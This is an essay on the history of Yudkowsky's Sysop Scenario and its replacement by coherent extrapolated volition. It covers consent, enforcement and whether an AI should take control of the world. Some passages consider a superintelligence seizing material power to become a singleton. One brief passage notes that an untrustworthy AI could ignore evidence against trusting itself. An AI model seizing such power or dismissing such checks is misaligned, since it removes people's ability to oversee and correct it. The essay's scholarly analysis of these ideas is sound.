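Bradbury's own answer to the challenge was a conscious girlfriend for a day. A 24-hour timer would take her apart, and she would have a built-in memory of having given informed consent to this. Yudkowsky was much less sure about this case. He called it "Probably child abuse" and "blazingly evil", but allowed that there might be a loophole, or even no problem at all. He suggested that there might be a woman somewhere who would not mind being copied, modified, used and erased to make another person a little happier. If she had reached this view through natural growth, without coercion or false beliefs, Bradbury could borrow a copy of her,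 and nothing would be wrong with it, however horrifying it looked.

By this standard Bradbury's version fails, since his companion remembers an agreement she never made. The borrowed copy is a harder case. Yudkowsky would let Bradbury modify her to suit himself, and after enough modification she is no longer the woman who agreed. She might also change her mind in the twenty-third hour. Since Yudkowsky considered every copy an independent citizen, the Sysop would presumably have to stop the timer, and the original woman's consent would count only while her copy still agreed.

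### Leaving Sysop space

Corwin also asked why he could not just leave. Yudkowsky replied that any starship would itself be made of SysopMatter. This explains why nobody could get away, but not why nobody should be allowed to. Yudkowsky did think the traveller would lose nothing, because the Sysop would stay invisible until somebody tried to torture someone. If torture is the only thing you can do outside but not inside, you should not be able to leave.

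A traveller might have better reasons, though. She might fear that the Sysop will go wrong one day, and want some people to be out of its reach. Worley described the choice as one between living free at the risk of destruction and living safely "inside a cage", and preferred the risk. Under a Sysop, nobody could take that risk. Leaving is the best answer anyone gave to the challenge, because it is a concrete act that many people would consider legitimate and that a Sysop would forbid.

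Fehlinger's case, in which everybody agrees to leave together, is even harder to refuse. Nobody alive would object, so they could only violate the volition of people they might later create and mistreat. Yudkowsky seems to have had such victims in mind when he wrote that if a catastrophe ever forced people to leave without a Sysop, "torture and child abuse" might return to the universe.

A ban on leaving treats a risk of harm as harm. Yudkowsky feared harm on such a scale that even a tiny risk is serious. If one traveller in a million built a hell polis with a trillion victims, each departure would produce a million victims on average. Many people would accept a ban on those grounds, but others would say that nobody may confine 999,999 innocent people because of what one other person might do. The two groups could agree completely about what everyone wants and still disagree about the ban.

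Similar cases would come up inside the Sysop's territory. Suppose a physicist wants to run an experiment, on her own property, that has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the solar system. With six billion inhabitants, that is six deaths on average. If every inhabitant has a veto, hardly anybody will be able to try anything new. Otherwise, the Sysop has to decide what probability is acceptable, and it cannot just look up what people want, because they want different things.

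The Sysop's arrival could itself violate people's volition. Yudkowsky's definition of Friendliness rules out violating anyone's "personal environment", yet the Sysop would put its machinery into everybody's land and belongings before asking them, though they might never notice. A Friendly AI could therefore become a Sysop only if it first accepted either that an unnoticed intrusion is not a violation or that preventing worse violations justifies the intrusion.

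### A companion who wants only one day

Suppose Bradbury tries again. He designs a companion who knows who made her and why, has no false memories, owns the matter she runs on, and can cancel the timer whenever she likes. But he has designed her to prefer one perfect day to a long life, so she lets the timer run out when the day ends.

One reasonable view is that her consent counts. She understands her situation and could have stopped the timer. Nobody else chose their character either, since people get theirs from evolution, their parents and chance. On this view, saving her would violate her volition, so the Sysop must not save her.

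One could also reasonably think that consent does not count when the person who benefits from it designed the person who gives it. On that view, Bradbury has killed her indirectly, and the Sysop should have refused to make her.

The Sysop cannot avoid taking a side. Every physical change goes through it, so if the timer runs out, the Sysop itself carries out the dissolution. Keeping her alive while it deliberates would also override her for that long. Suppose a whole community came to regard short, chosen lives as the best kind. The Sysop would have to protect their custom or abolish it, and either choice would enforce a moral opinion that many people living under the Sysop reject.

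Yudkowsky's statements about consent do not settle the case. Earlier on the day of the challenge, he had discussed simulations whose inhabitants do not know that they are simulated. He thought these might be acceptable if the simulated personality would consent and be willing to take its real memories back afterwards. He considered himself one of the few historical figures who might qualify, because he could imagine agreeing to be hurt and "effectively annihilated" for a good enough reason. But if hypothetical consent is enough, a designer can meet that condition by creating someone who would consent.

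Creators would have no right to command the minds they make, but this does not help much. They would still have some control over what they create, and a creator who decides what a mind wants has little need to give it orders. The issue had come up on the list before. *PHIL* (1999), a post on whether it is ethical to create "special purpose sentients", contrasted minds that can choose their own agendas with programs that people build to serve their needs.

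Yudkowsky thought that creators had duties, such as giving each new mind a minimum amount of living space. But a mind that does not exist yet cannot agree to or refuse its creation, so any claim it has on its creator, whether to living space or to a character that wants to go on living, must rest on something other than consent.

The Sysop could still be neutral about more of people's lives than most governments have been. It would have no reason to care about anyone's religion, diet, sexual tastes or number of limbs, as long as everyone involved was clearly a person and clearly willing.

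### Would the Sysop decide correctly?

A list member posting as Emlyn objected that nobody could answer the challenge because nobody knew what the Sysop would forbid, and asked whether Yudkowsky knew. Yudkowsky replied that what matters is to what extent you expect the Sysop to decide such cases correctly.

This answer has merit. Yudkowsky had just given several incompatible opinions of Bradbury's companion in one paragraph. If he had needed to program a verdict, he would have had to pick one, and a powerful machine would have enforced his guess. He wrote in the 2001 paper that the field of Friendly AI did not consist of drawing up "endless lists of proscriptions". Similarly, legislators require reasonable care rather than listing every careless act. They leave judges to work out what counts as reasonable when a new kind of accident happens.

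Yudkowsky's AI would treat its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis and look for evidence about it. In one of his examples, the AI does not know whether Friendliness requires X or Y. It has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly if it asks the programmers and a 50 per cent chance if it does not, so it has a reason to ask. Because it would also study how the programmers reach their judgments, it could decide cases they had never considered.

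All this assumes that there is a correct answer to find. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) complained that the Institute's earlier guidelines, which had the 2001 paper as background, relied on terms like "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. Yudkowsky had already replied to this kind of objection in the 2001 paper. He argued that a clever arguer may be able to make a description of a computer mouse fit a keyboard, but hardly anybody confuses the two. In the same way, he expected at least 95 per cent of people to agree that an AI should not exterminate humanity to solve a mathematical problem.

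For less obvious cases, Yudkowsky relied on what humans have in common. He imagined a boy who wants a whole candy bar and a girl who wants to split it evenly. Giving the boy three quarters would not be a fair compromise, because an even split was already fair. Yudkowsky thought that if 95 per cent of humanity agrees about this, the other 5 per cent, who each want the entire solar system for themselves, should not affect the result. Their wishes favour different people and so largely cancel out, while the majority's shared sense of fairness adds up.

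This works well for candy bars, where people disagree mainly because each of them wants more. Disagreements about consent often have other causes. Two people who have nothing to gain and agree on every fact about a dying patient may still disagree about whether a doctor should help her die. A superintelligence might find that one of them has made a mistake in reasoning, or that both have reasoned well from different starting points, in which case "correctly" has no clear meaning. Yudkowsky suggested a majority vote for any disagreements that remained, though he doubted it would be necessary. A vote may be sensible, but it is not neutral towards the people who lose.

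Yudkowsky also required that any remaining disagreement make little difference to each human, compared with what everybody gains. Bradbury's case meets this requirement, since he would lose a girlfriend but receive immortality and a six-billionth of the solar system. But for the companion, everything depends on the verdict. She would also have no part in reaching it, because Yudkowsky based the answer on what humans have in common, and humans would decide before she existed.

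A Friendly AI would also have to judge the objection that it is "morally unacceptable to implement any one underlying moral rule", including this one. Yudkowsky listed this objection among the "factual statements" that, if true, would lead the AI to prefer many independent civilisations to a Sysop. The objection is not factual in any ordinary sense, and no prediction about what a Sysop would do could confirm or refute it.

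The AI might even reject the rule about volition. Yudkowsky described fulfilling requests and relieving involuntary pain as "interim results", which a mature AI could replace with something better. That protects people if the rule turns out to be a mistake, but anyone who accepts a Sysop because it will only enforce consent is relying on it to keep that rule.

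## From planned design to abandoned prediction, 2000 to 2003

In March 2000, Yudkowsky wanted to build the Sysop. By the end of 2001 he was calling it a prediction about what a Friendly AI would choose, and by June 2002 he wished he had never brought it up. He stopped promoting the idea without saying it was wrong, and the reasons he gave were about how people reacted to it.

### A default in case there was nothing better

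In his first posts to den Otter, Yudkowsky planned for somebody to write "Sysop instructions" and for a seed AI to carry them out. But he also called the instructions mere suggestions, because of what he then believed about morality.

Yudkowsky thought that above some level of intelligence, higher than any human has reached, a mind can see which moral decisions are objectively correct. Den Otter asked whether this meant that superior intelligence gave an AI superior morality. Yudkowsky said no. He argued that it did not matter who the superintelligence was, because it would use reasoning that he and den Otter would both accept if they were smart enough.

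He was not certain that an objective morality existed, so he planned for two cases. If it did, every sufficiently intelligent mind would arrive at the same ultimate goals, and the instructions would make no difference. Uploading would not help den Otter either, since his upgraded mind would end up with those goals too. If there was no objective morality, the AI would have no reason to drop the goals it started with. He meant the Sysop for the second case, as "a default and maximally happy scenario for the human species".

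Den Otter objected that a Sysop which forbade harm would presuppose that Yudkowsky already knew what was right. Yudkowsky could answer that if there is no objective morality, no arrangement is objectively better than a Sysop, and if there is one, the AI will find it and discard the Sysop suggestion. But if the correct morality required den Otter's death, the Sysop instructions would not save him. Yudkowsky wrote that he would welcome the discovery of an objective meaning, that den Otter would not, and that fortunately neither of them could influence the outcome. Hostile goals of this kind were among the possible failures he had in mind when he gave a Sysop a 30 per cent chance.

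The two cases also omit the possibility that an AI abandons or misreads its instructions and ends up with goals that are neither objectively correct nor intended by its makers.

Yudkowsky's later autobiographical essay *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes how he came to want a default. In 1997 he had believed that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and that nobody therefore had a good reason to fight over who built it. In 2000 it occurred to him that some people would prefer not to be killed even if life turned out to be meaningless, and so had a reason to support a different project. His example was Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute and would probably rather not die, whether or not life had meaning. Yudkowsky therefore began to work out a "fallback morality", which he saw as a fix for one small flaw in a finished theory.

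The essay does not mention the Sysop, but the default in the March posts has the same purpose. The dates do not quite fit, because Yudkowsky was already offering den Otter a default four months before the Institute was created. He may have combined two memories. It seems at least as likely that the idea was prompted by den Otter, who had told him at length that he did not want to be at an AI's mercy.

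The Sysop was still a design in September 2000. A list member warned that nobody yet had a reasonably complete grasp of the problems of creating a more powerful mind. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that if he had to, he could write a complete set of Sysop Instructions immediately by taking some "dangerous shortcuts", mostly a temporary reliance on trustworthy humans. By the time the seed AI was finished, he expected to know how to make the AI itself trustworthy enough.

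### Giving up on objective morality

By April 2001 the plan no longer depended on objective morality. In the 2001 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that he had spent "at least one or two years" relying entirely on the possibility that it existed. The glossary now called it "Probably nonexistent". An objective morality would have to be a set of purely factual statements that could persuade any intelligent mind to pursue a particular goal, even a mind that started with no goals. Yudkowsky compared it to a meaning of life that you could explain to a rock.

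The argument that had led Yudkowsky there starts from a rule he thought was embedded very deeply in the human mind, that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. If a goal is worth having, something valid must make it so, and that thing needs a valid cause of its own. But the chain of causes goes back to a time before life, when there was only matter, which is neither valid nor invalid. Applied consistently, the rule leaves nothing worth wanting unless an objective morality exists to end the regress. For a couple of years he had therefore rejected every reason for action except the chance that such a morality existed.

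He escaped by noticing that the rule also eliminates itself, because if nothing is desirable, neither is applying the rule. He had also realised that even an objective morality might need some starting content, which somebody would then have to work out.

The self-elimination argument shows only that nobody has to follow the rule to the end, not that any particular goal is valid. Yudkowsky admitted that he was "still slightly shaky" on what should replace the rule. He settled for an AI that would judge each part of its moral outlook by the rest, much as human philosophers do.

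In the 2000 plan, bad default instructions would matter only if there was no objective morality to replace them. In 2001, Yudkowsky thought there probably wasn't one, so the AI would have to use what it had learned from its makers to find and correct their mistakes. Detailed instructions to set up a particular political arrangement were a poor fit for such an AI, because the arrangement might be one of those mistakes.

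### What would overturn the Sysop

The 2001 paper treats the Sysop as a conclusion the AI might reach. In Yudkowsky's design, a subgoal is worth only as much as its predicted contribution to the supergoal. He compared an AI whose subgoal overrides its supergoal to someone who puts on their shoes before their socks. An AI that wanted a Sysop only because it expected one to help people flourish would drop the plan if it discovered that a Sysop would make everyone miserable, but an AI that wanted a Sysop for its own sake would build one anyway.

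Yudkowsky concluded that the programmers do not get to choose between a Sysop and many polises, or even to decide whether the AI should run anything. He thought the Transition Guide should race to superintelligence and acquire as much material power as it could, but only because he believed that power corrupts humans and not minds in general. If he was wrong about that, the Friendly decision might be never to acquire the power, and the AI had to be able to make that decision.

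The case for a Sysop would collapse if the deck-of-cards and hell-polis problems were unreal, if a Sysop could not solve them, or if it frustrated the people who hate Sysops too much. Yudkowsky listed three more statements which, if true, would oblige a Friendly AI to prefer many independent civilisations:

- Nobody can trust any single entity with power.
- Depending on one system for everything is too dangerous.
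- Building a world on a single basic moral rule is wrong, whatever the rule says.

Apart from the one about moral rules, these statements are at least partly factual, but an AI would need more than facts to act on them. Suppose that a Sysop has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, while in a world of polises 1 per cent of people are certain to be tortured. The expected number of victims is the same. To choose between them, the AI would have to decide whether torture is worse than death and whether the end of humanity is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, and it could not settle either question by prediction.

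The statement about trust has a different difficulty, because the AI that has to assess it is itself a single entity seeking power. An untrustworthy AI could ignore the finding or decide that it was the exception. The test is useful mainly when a well-meaning AI foresees that it might change for the worse.

Yudkowsky also argued for Friendly AI without relying on a Sysop. He imagined AIs of roughly human ability taking jobs in the existing economy. An AI working on nanotechnology, for example, might help with defences but refuse to develop weapons. He thought a Sysop would remove such problems entirely, but that trustworthy nonhuman altruists would still "calm down the world considerably". The Institute could therefore stop talking about the Sysop and still continue its programme.

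### A prediction that the programmers could act on

In March 2001, Yudkowsky told Fehlinger that the Sysop was "my prediction", based on Friendliness and his own picture of the world. If he was wrong and a Sysop was unnecessary, he expected that a Friendly superintelligence would never come up with the idea. In December he again called the Sysop "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", and said that the first Friendly superintelligence would determine whether anybody needed one.

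By December he was writing that the only use of discussing the scenario was to let people keep saying there were "no known unsolvable problems between us and the Singularity". He thought everybody might be able to have unrestricted technology without hurting anyone, for reasons nobody yet understood. If not, the scenario was at least one known solution.

Yudkowsky could stop claiming that a Sysop was likely, but as long as he used it to show that the problem of war between transhumans had a solution, he still had to defend it as possible and tolerable. A person who thought the problem was unsolvable would not be reassured by a solution that would break down or that seemed as bad as the war.

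Calling the Sysop Scenario a prediction answers critics who thought a few programmers wanted to impose their own politics on the solar system. It is a weaker answer to Leitl, who pointed out in June 2002 that creating an entity to make the decision is also a decision. Yudkowsky replied that he would exert no "undue influence" over it, meaning that the outcome should not depend on who had built the AI. The programmers would serve only as sample humans, and if Leitl was saner than Yudkowsky, even an AI that Yudkowsky had built should have no special reason to listen to him.

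If Yudkowsky and Leitl each led a team that built a Friendly AI on this principle, and both AIs chose the same arrangement, it would be hard to argue that either man had imposed his own preference. But if one AI chose a Sysop and the other a hundred polises, whoever finished first would in effect have chosen for everybody. Yudkowsky expected competent teams to get the same result, but nobody could test this, and the first AI to take off would probably be the only one that mattered.

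The builders would be responsible for the launch even if their AIs agreed. A president who appoints a judge, fairly sure how the judge will rule on a question, is partly responsible for that ruling even though she doesn't decide the case. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought the Transition Guide would probably choose a Sysop, so he would have launched it expecting one. Had he been less sure, he would have been less responsible for that outcome, but he would also have been asking people to accept an AI without knowing what it would do.

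His better defence, which he gave to Leitl, was that the future held either a successful Singularity or extinction, so declining to build a Friendly AI would not leave the world as it was. If that is true, somebody has to decide, and it makes sense to hand as much of the decision as possible to a mind wiser than the builders. Leitl did not think it was true. Their disagreement therefore depended much more on whether people could prevent or delay superintelligence than on the difference between a prediction and a decision.

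### The Institute drops the word

The Institute had begun to drop the Sysop from its public material by the summer of 2001. On 3 August, after Sandberg warned how the idea would sound to outsiders, Atkins told him that the Institute had "pretty much wiped out all references to this on our website months ago". Atkins asked for feedback on the new term, "Transition Guide".

This was a change in presentation. In the same message, Atkins called the Sysop a "quite possibly superior solution" and said he had not yet seen a better one. The removal was also incomplete. Seven weeks earlier, the Institute had published *Creating Friendly AI*, which included a section on the Sysop Scenario, though Atkins may not have been counting a long technical paper.

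A Transition Guide differs from a Sysop, since it might decide against having one. The new term shifted attention from an outcome that many people disliked to the process that might lead to it. A critic could call this evasive, since Yudkowsky still expected the process to end in a Sysop. But the term also fitted his theory better, because the programmers were supposed to build a Transition Guide and leave the rest to it.

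The Institute replaced more of its old material the next year. In an October 2002 post, *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, Yudkowsky announced that the outdated "An Introduction to the Singularity" was offline. The replacements included twelve short introductory articles. The topics he listed for them included Friendly AI, seed AI, nanotechnology and uploading, but not the Sysop.

By then Yudkowsky had publicly regretted bringing up the Sysop. On 9 June 2002, while arguing with Leitl about absolute enforcement, he wrote that he "should never have raised the damn subject in the first place" if it was going to prevent people from understanding the basic principles of Friendly AI. He thought the Sysop made readers picture a "tribal chief", and that Leitl had just done so again. Leitl had asked whether the AI would let the people it controlled judge what was moral, while Yudkowsky was trying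 to explain how a growing AI, which controlled nobody, would learn morality from its programmers.

Yudkowsky said that the Sysop Scenario was "logically separate" from Friendly AI, that he had already stopped talking about it, and that only "inertia from earlier online writings" kept it going. This was not quite accurate, as he had explained on the list a month earlier how a Sysop would recognise a violation. He probably meant that he no longer raised the subject himself.

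In June he sounded less committed to the Sysop than before, though he did not call it a bad idea and still saw nothing wrong with physically blocking harmful acts. He divided the scenario into two assumptions, that an AI could gain control of the hardware level of reality and that it would be moral to do so, and allowed that Leitl might be right to reject the second. He also said that a Friendly seed AI would not necessarily become a singleton, which was only "one of the options". The 2001 paper had called a Sysop likely. He may have lowered his estimate, or he may just have been tired of defending the scenario.

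### The reassessment of late 2002

A few months later, Yudkowsky changed his mind about something more basic. Yudkowsky (2008) recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that in late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised what they would have done, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything. He compared himself to someone who had intended to build a gun, load it, put it to his own head and pull the trigger.

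He traced the mistake to a belief that the future was indestructible. He had assumed that if humanity survived long enough to create superintelligence, the result would be too smart to go wrong. Even after he took up Friendly AI, failure had not felt like a real possibility. He now decided that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write an AI.

The essay does not mention the Sysop, and the designs Yudkowsky condemns in it are about three years older. But he also blamed his 2001 self for not stopping, and criticised his careful arguments for going ahead at full speed. He had made an argument of this kind to den Otter in March 2000, when he recommended developing a Sysop as fast as possible because its chances were better than those of uploading. In the essay, he wrote that he had not been "graded on a curve", and that the best available project could still kill everyone.

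The old comparison is still valid. If a Sysop and uploading are the only choices, it makes sense to take the one with the better odds. But by his own estimate the Sysop would probably fail, which is a strong reason to look for a third option, such as waiting until more is known. The late-2002 reassessment therefore undermines the case for building a Sysop quickly. It leaves open whether a properly built AI would choose to become one, and whether people would be better off if it did.

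Yudkowsky wrote the essay about six years after the events, but his admission that he was not ready differs greatly from his earlier estimates of difficulty. In March 2000, he told sayke that specifying a Sysop would be extremely hard but "comparatively trivial" next to creating intelligence, which he thought was more than ten times as hard. The 2001 paper likewise predicted that even a project in a hurry would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI.

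Yudkowsky still saw AI as the way to superintelligence. A reader of the 2008 essay quoted a 9 December 2002 post in which he said he would like organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence and would gladly give them his ideas. He thought the work would need at least a hundred million dollars a year and a solution to the legal problems with the US Food and Drug Administration, and that humanity was not paying enough attention to provide either. The reader asked whether he wrote this before or after he changed his mind, but the date alone is not enough to tell.

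Yudkowsky does not seem to have explicitly retracted the Sysop on SL4 between 2002 and 2004, although a passing remark would be easy to miss in an archive of that size. In May 2004, he introduced his theory of collective volition as an update to the part of Friendly AI theory that describes the AI's objective, and in June he was explaining it to the list.

He later told readers on his homepage to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. This disowned both the den Otter posts and the 2001 paper, but he didn't say which of their ideas he had rejected. He did express doubts in 2004 about the rule at the centre of the Sysop, a ban on affecting people without their consent.

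## What coherent extrapolated volition took from the Sysop and what it changed

In June 2004, the Foresight Institute ran a notice, *Update to Friendly AI theory* (Yudkowsky, 2004), about a new essay on what a Friendly AI is supposed to do. The essay was first titled "Collective Volition" and later *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV). It addresses what people should intend if they can build a superintelligence that reliably does what they intend. The Sysop Scenario was an earlier answer to that question.

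The essay doesn't use the word "Sysop", but Yudkowsky makes two references that connect it to the earlier idea. He mentions Egan's *Diaspora*, the novel with which he had opened his account of the Sysop in 2001. He also writes that he used to be a "protected memory" libertarian who ruled out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch", though he doesn't say when. Protected memory is computer memory that other programs cannot access, so the phrase describes a person whom nobody can affect without consent, which is the Sysop's rule. Any further links are inferences from similarities between the two proposals.

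No direct comparison of the two by Yudkowsky has come to light, though one would settle the matter. By 2004 he had been trying to get away from the Sysop for some time. In December 2001, he broke off an argument by writing, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked." In 2004 he required anyone who wanted to argue on SL4 about what sort of world CEV would produce to donate to the Institute first, at rates from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. People could still point out problems for free. Asking whether CEV would choose a Sysop would presumably have required a donation, which may have discouraged people from asking.

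### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says his volition is for box B, because he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

A helper who knows Fred's volition still has to choose how to act on it. The helper could tell Fred where the diamond is, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake and learn from it. Yudkowsky lists all of these options, which differ a good deal in how much they leave to Fred.

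In the Sysop writings, "volition" had meant something closer to Fred's decision. In August 2001, Brian Atkins described the Sysop as "protecting what you want and how you want to live", meaning the wants people already have. A Sysop might have mentioned the diamond, but if Fred owned both boxes and insisted on opening box A, it would have had no reason to stop him.

Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code Fred would want a Friendly AI to have. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and the program he then wrote might depend on what he had learned along the way. But even today's Fred would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is. His volition is therefore clear on some questions and unsettled on others.

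Yudkowsky did not want people to treat their friends this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that, because humans are bad at such predictions and too fond of meddling in other people's lives for their own good. He thought a genie needed different precautions. If Fred angrily ordered it to stop warning him, granting a wish that would kill him still seemed to Yudkowsky little better than shooting him. He had earlier used the same distinction between humans and AIs to defend the Sysop, which would obey people's requests, but by 2004 he used it to justify an AI that could look past them.

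### What the AI would work out

Yudkowsky defines CEV "in poetic terms" as what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together". The AI would start from a detailed model of each person's mind. Ideally, its result would match the opinion you would give after gaining new knowledge, thinking for a year, and growing up for fifty years.

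Fred's boxes illustrate knowing more. To illustrate thinking faster, Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, she would see a better way that uses only three ropes and a teddy bear.

Being more the person you wish you were can reverse a decision. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If the AI extrapolates a Fred with less hatred, that Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition. Growing up together means that the AI also models how people influence one another, since nobody develops in isolation.

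Yudkowsky names three quantities that make an extrapolation less reliable:

- Spread is unpredictability. If there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute, your volition about the banana has spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would reject the banana if you got it and complain if you did not.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain your volition to you as you are now. At a short distance you would readily agree, at a medium distance you would need long education and argument, and at a long distance you would find the result incomprehensible.

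The AI would then look for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many people's volitions, with little muddle or spread and no strong opposition. It would leave options open where humanity's future depends on choices people have not yet made. People would also influence which of their desires the AI counts, and the process could rewrite or replace itself if they wanted.

Hibbard objected in 2005 that the extrapolation might not converge on any agreement. Yudkowsky had allowed for this, but he expected agreement because he thought opposing hatreds would cancel out and shared goodwill would add up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. The 2001 example of the boy and girl with the candy bar had made the same point. If a young AI did face too much spread and muddle, Yudkowsky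 wrote, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. But shutting down is safe only if nobody else builds a superintelligence in the meantime, and he thought plenty of people were careless enough to try.

### Why preventing something needs less agreement

Coherence depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might prevail over a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. How much agreement is required also depends on what the AI would use it for. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and to "listen carefully for 'no'".

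Yudkowsky reasoned that steering humanity into one narrow possibility closes off far more of the future than ruling one out. If humanity had 1,000 equally likely futures, for example, choosing one would close off the other 999, while ruling one out would leave 999 open. He sometimes measured influence over the future in bits, and counted a free choice among three designs as 1.6 bits. On that scale, choosing one future out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and ruling one out takes about 0.0014, roughly 7,000 times less.

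It also matters how far the extrapolated wishes are from what we can understand now. Suppose our distant descendants have an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. A wiser self can warn you about a mistake without fully explaining why, but it needs a much better case to tell you how to live.

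The Sysop had a similar bias, since it put preventing harm ahead of granting requests. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because Yudkowsky derives the 2004 version from the difficulty of predicting what people would want and never mentions the earlier rule.

Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky changed his mind about requiring broad agreement for every large step, because it might make his first design too hard to replace. He wrote that compromise is itself a rule, and that people will hardly ever get rid of it if they have to compromise on how to do so. He left the original passage unchanged but reclassified these rules as features of a "Nice Place to Live", which humanity might or might not choose.

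### A way of choosing and a place to live

An initial dynamic is the process an AI is first set to run. It is meant to determine what arrangement humanity wants, which could be another superintelligence, a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all. A Nice Place to Live is one such arrangement, with rules for people's lives. Yudkowsky admitted that he had confused the two while writing the essay.

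By this distinction, the Sysop is a Nice Place to Live, though this classification is an inference. Yudkowsky had described who would own the planets, what would happen to a man who builds a laser, and how much living space a new mind should receive. The "Sysop instructions" of March 2000 seem to do what the essay warns against, which is to write a place to live into the starting design. The nearest thing to an initial dynamic in the 2001 paper is the Transition Guide, which would decide whether there should be a Sysop.

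Yudkowsky gives several reasons for leaving such rules out. The rules are guesses, so each one adds a chance of error. They are also complicated, because a Sysop needs definitions of a citizen, property and consent, and the Extropians had found difficult cases for all three in a single evening. And they are only a means to an end, as he had already said of the Sysop in 2001. An AI that can work out what humanity wants should also be able to work out these rules, if people want them.

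The argument from complexity need not count against CEV, even though modelling six billion minds and how they would change is surely harder than refusing to build a laser. In 2001 Yudkowsky already wanted an AI that could study human moral judgments and improve on them, and adding fixed rules to such an AI would make it more complicated.

He also thought such rules would be hard to remove. Under the Sysop's division of the solar system, for example, each of six billion people would own a share, and taking any of it back would violate the owner's volition. If everyone had to agree to a new division, and each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about 0.25 per cent. A mistake in the original division would therefore probably be permanent.

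His last reason was that these rules are "too much fun to speculate about", which he presumably knew from four years of arguing about hell polises and Sysop skins. He wrote that when he first recognised, at twenty, that he might choose the wrong morality for an AI, he did not spend "even a fraction of a second" planning a New World Order. But in March 2000, when he was twenty, he told den Otter how a Sysop would divide up the solar system. That was a plan for a new world order, though he could fairly say that he had offered it only as a default.

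### Rules like the laws of nature

Yudkowsky thought CEV might also work as a Nice Place to Live, with some additions. Humanity's volition would then choose a small set of background rules rather than try to perfect every detail of people's lives. The rules would be more like the behavior of nature than like laws, and people should be able to learn all of them in a reasonable time. His example of a current background rule is that everyone ages, weakens and dies, and he wanted the opposite rule.

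Coherent extrapolated volition probably most resembles the Sysop in its picture of a superintelligence that works like a law of nature. In the 2001 paper, Yudkowsky suggested that volition might play the role in a Sysop's world that gravity plays in ours. When Leitl called absolute enforcement evil in June 2002, Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics are evil. He still used the comparison after the 2004 essay. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a good superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules and fades into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", before vanishing when people no longer need it. But he considered this only the opinion of one human mind, and said he was "barred from programming any such consideration directly into a Friendly AI".

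In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky (2009) explained why he liked rules of this kind. People do not pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they understand it and know it has no exceptions, but they would pray to anything that resembled a god. He therefore thought the least harmful gift might be a world with better rules, stable enough for people to plan their lives around, and no "meddling gods" beyond that.

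Even a small favour can take away a person's control over her life. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000, predicts that you will earn $999,750, and gives you the other $250. If you had done nothing, the AI would have given you the whole million, so your work made no difference to the result. One side of his imaginary debate argues that the AI would interfere less if it gave you $1,000,000 and left you to earn anything beyond that, because every dollar you earned would then add to your total.

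On this view, the Sysop's refusal to build a laser is fairly harmless, but its readiness to grant every other wish might be a problem. Stable rules applied without regard to individuals are more like Worley's Unix Scenario than a Sysop. A commenter on the 2009 post raised the old difficulty that the rules people want concern complicated, high-level things, so applying them may take intelligence, and people could end up living under an alien mind after all.

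### First aid and the programmers

Samantha Atkins, who had questioned the Sysop in 2000, asked why humanity should not improve itself instead of relying on an "alien 'gift'". Yudkowsky answered that CEV would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". He guessed that people would want it to apply "emergency first aid to human civilization" and let humanity do its own work. First aid would not require precise predictions. The AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to some measure, even if it could not predict any particular person's vote.

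The Sysop would also have left people mostly alone, but it was more like a permanent guard. In 2004, Yudkowsky described how the AI's role under CEV could shrink as people became wiser. Their actual decisions would move closer to their volitions, until they could vote instead. Den Otter's temporary Sysop would have stepped aside once people were equally powerful, whereas CEV would wait until their judgment had improved.

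Yudkowsky still wanted the programmers to have no special standing, calling them "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. As a test, he asked what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. They would ignore any advice to adopt his values, so he could only recommend a procedure he would be willing to follow himself. He thought both sides could agree to extrapolate everyone's volition.

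Part of this discussion reads like a reply to Leitl, though Yudkowsky does not name him. Yudkowsky repeated the phrase "undue influence" from their June 2002 argument and conceded Leitl's point: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He accepted that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different futures, and thought this tolerable if all those futures were good places to live.

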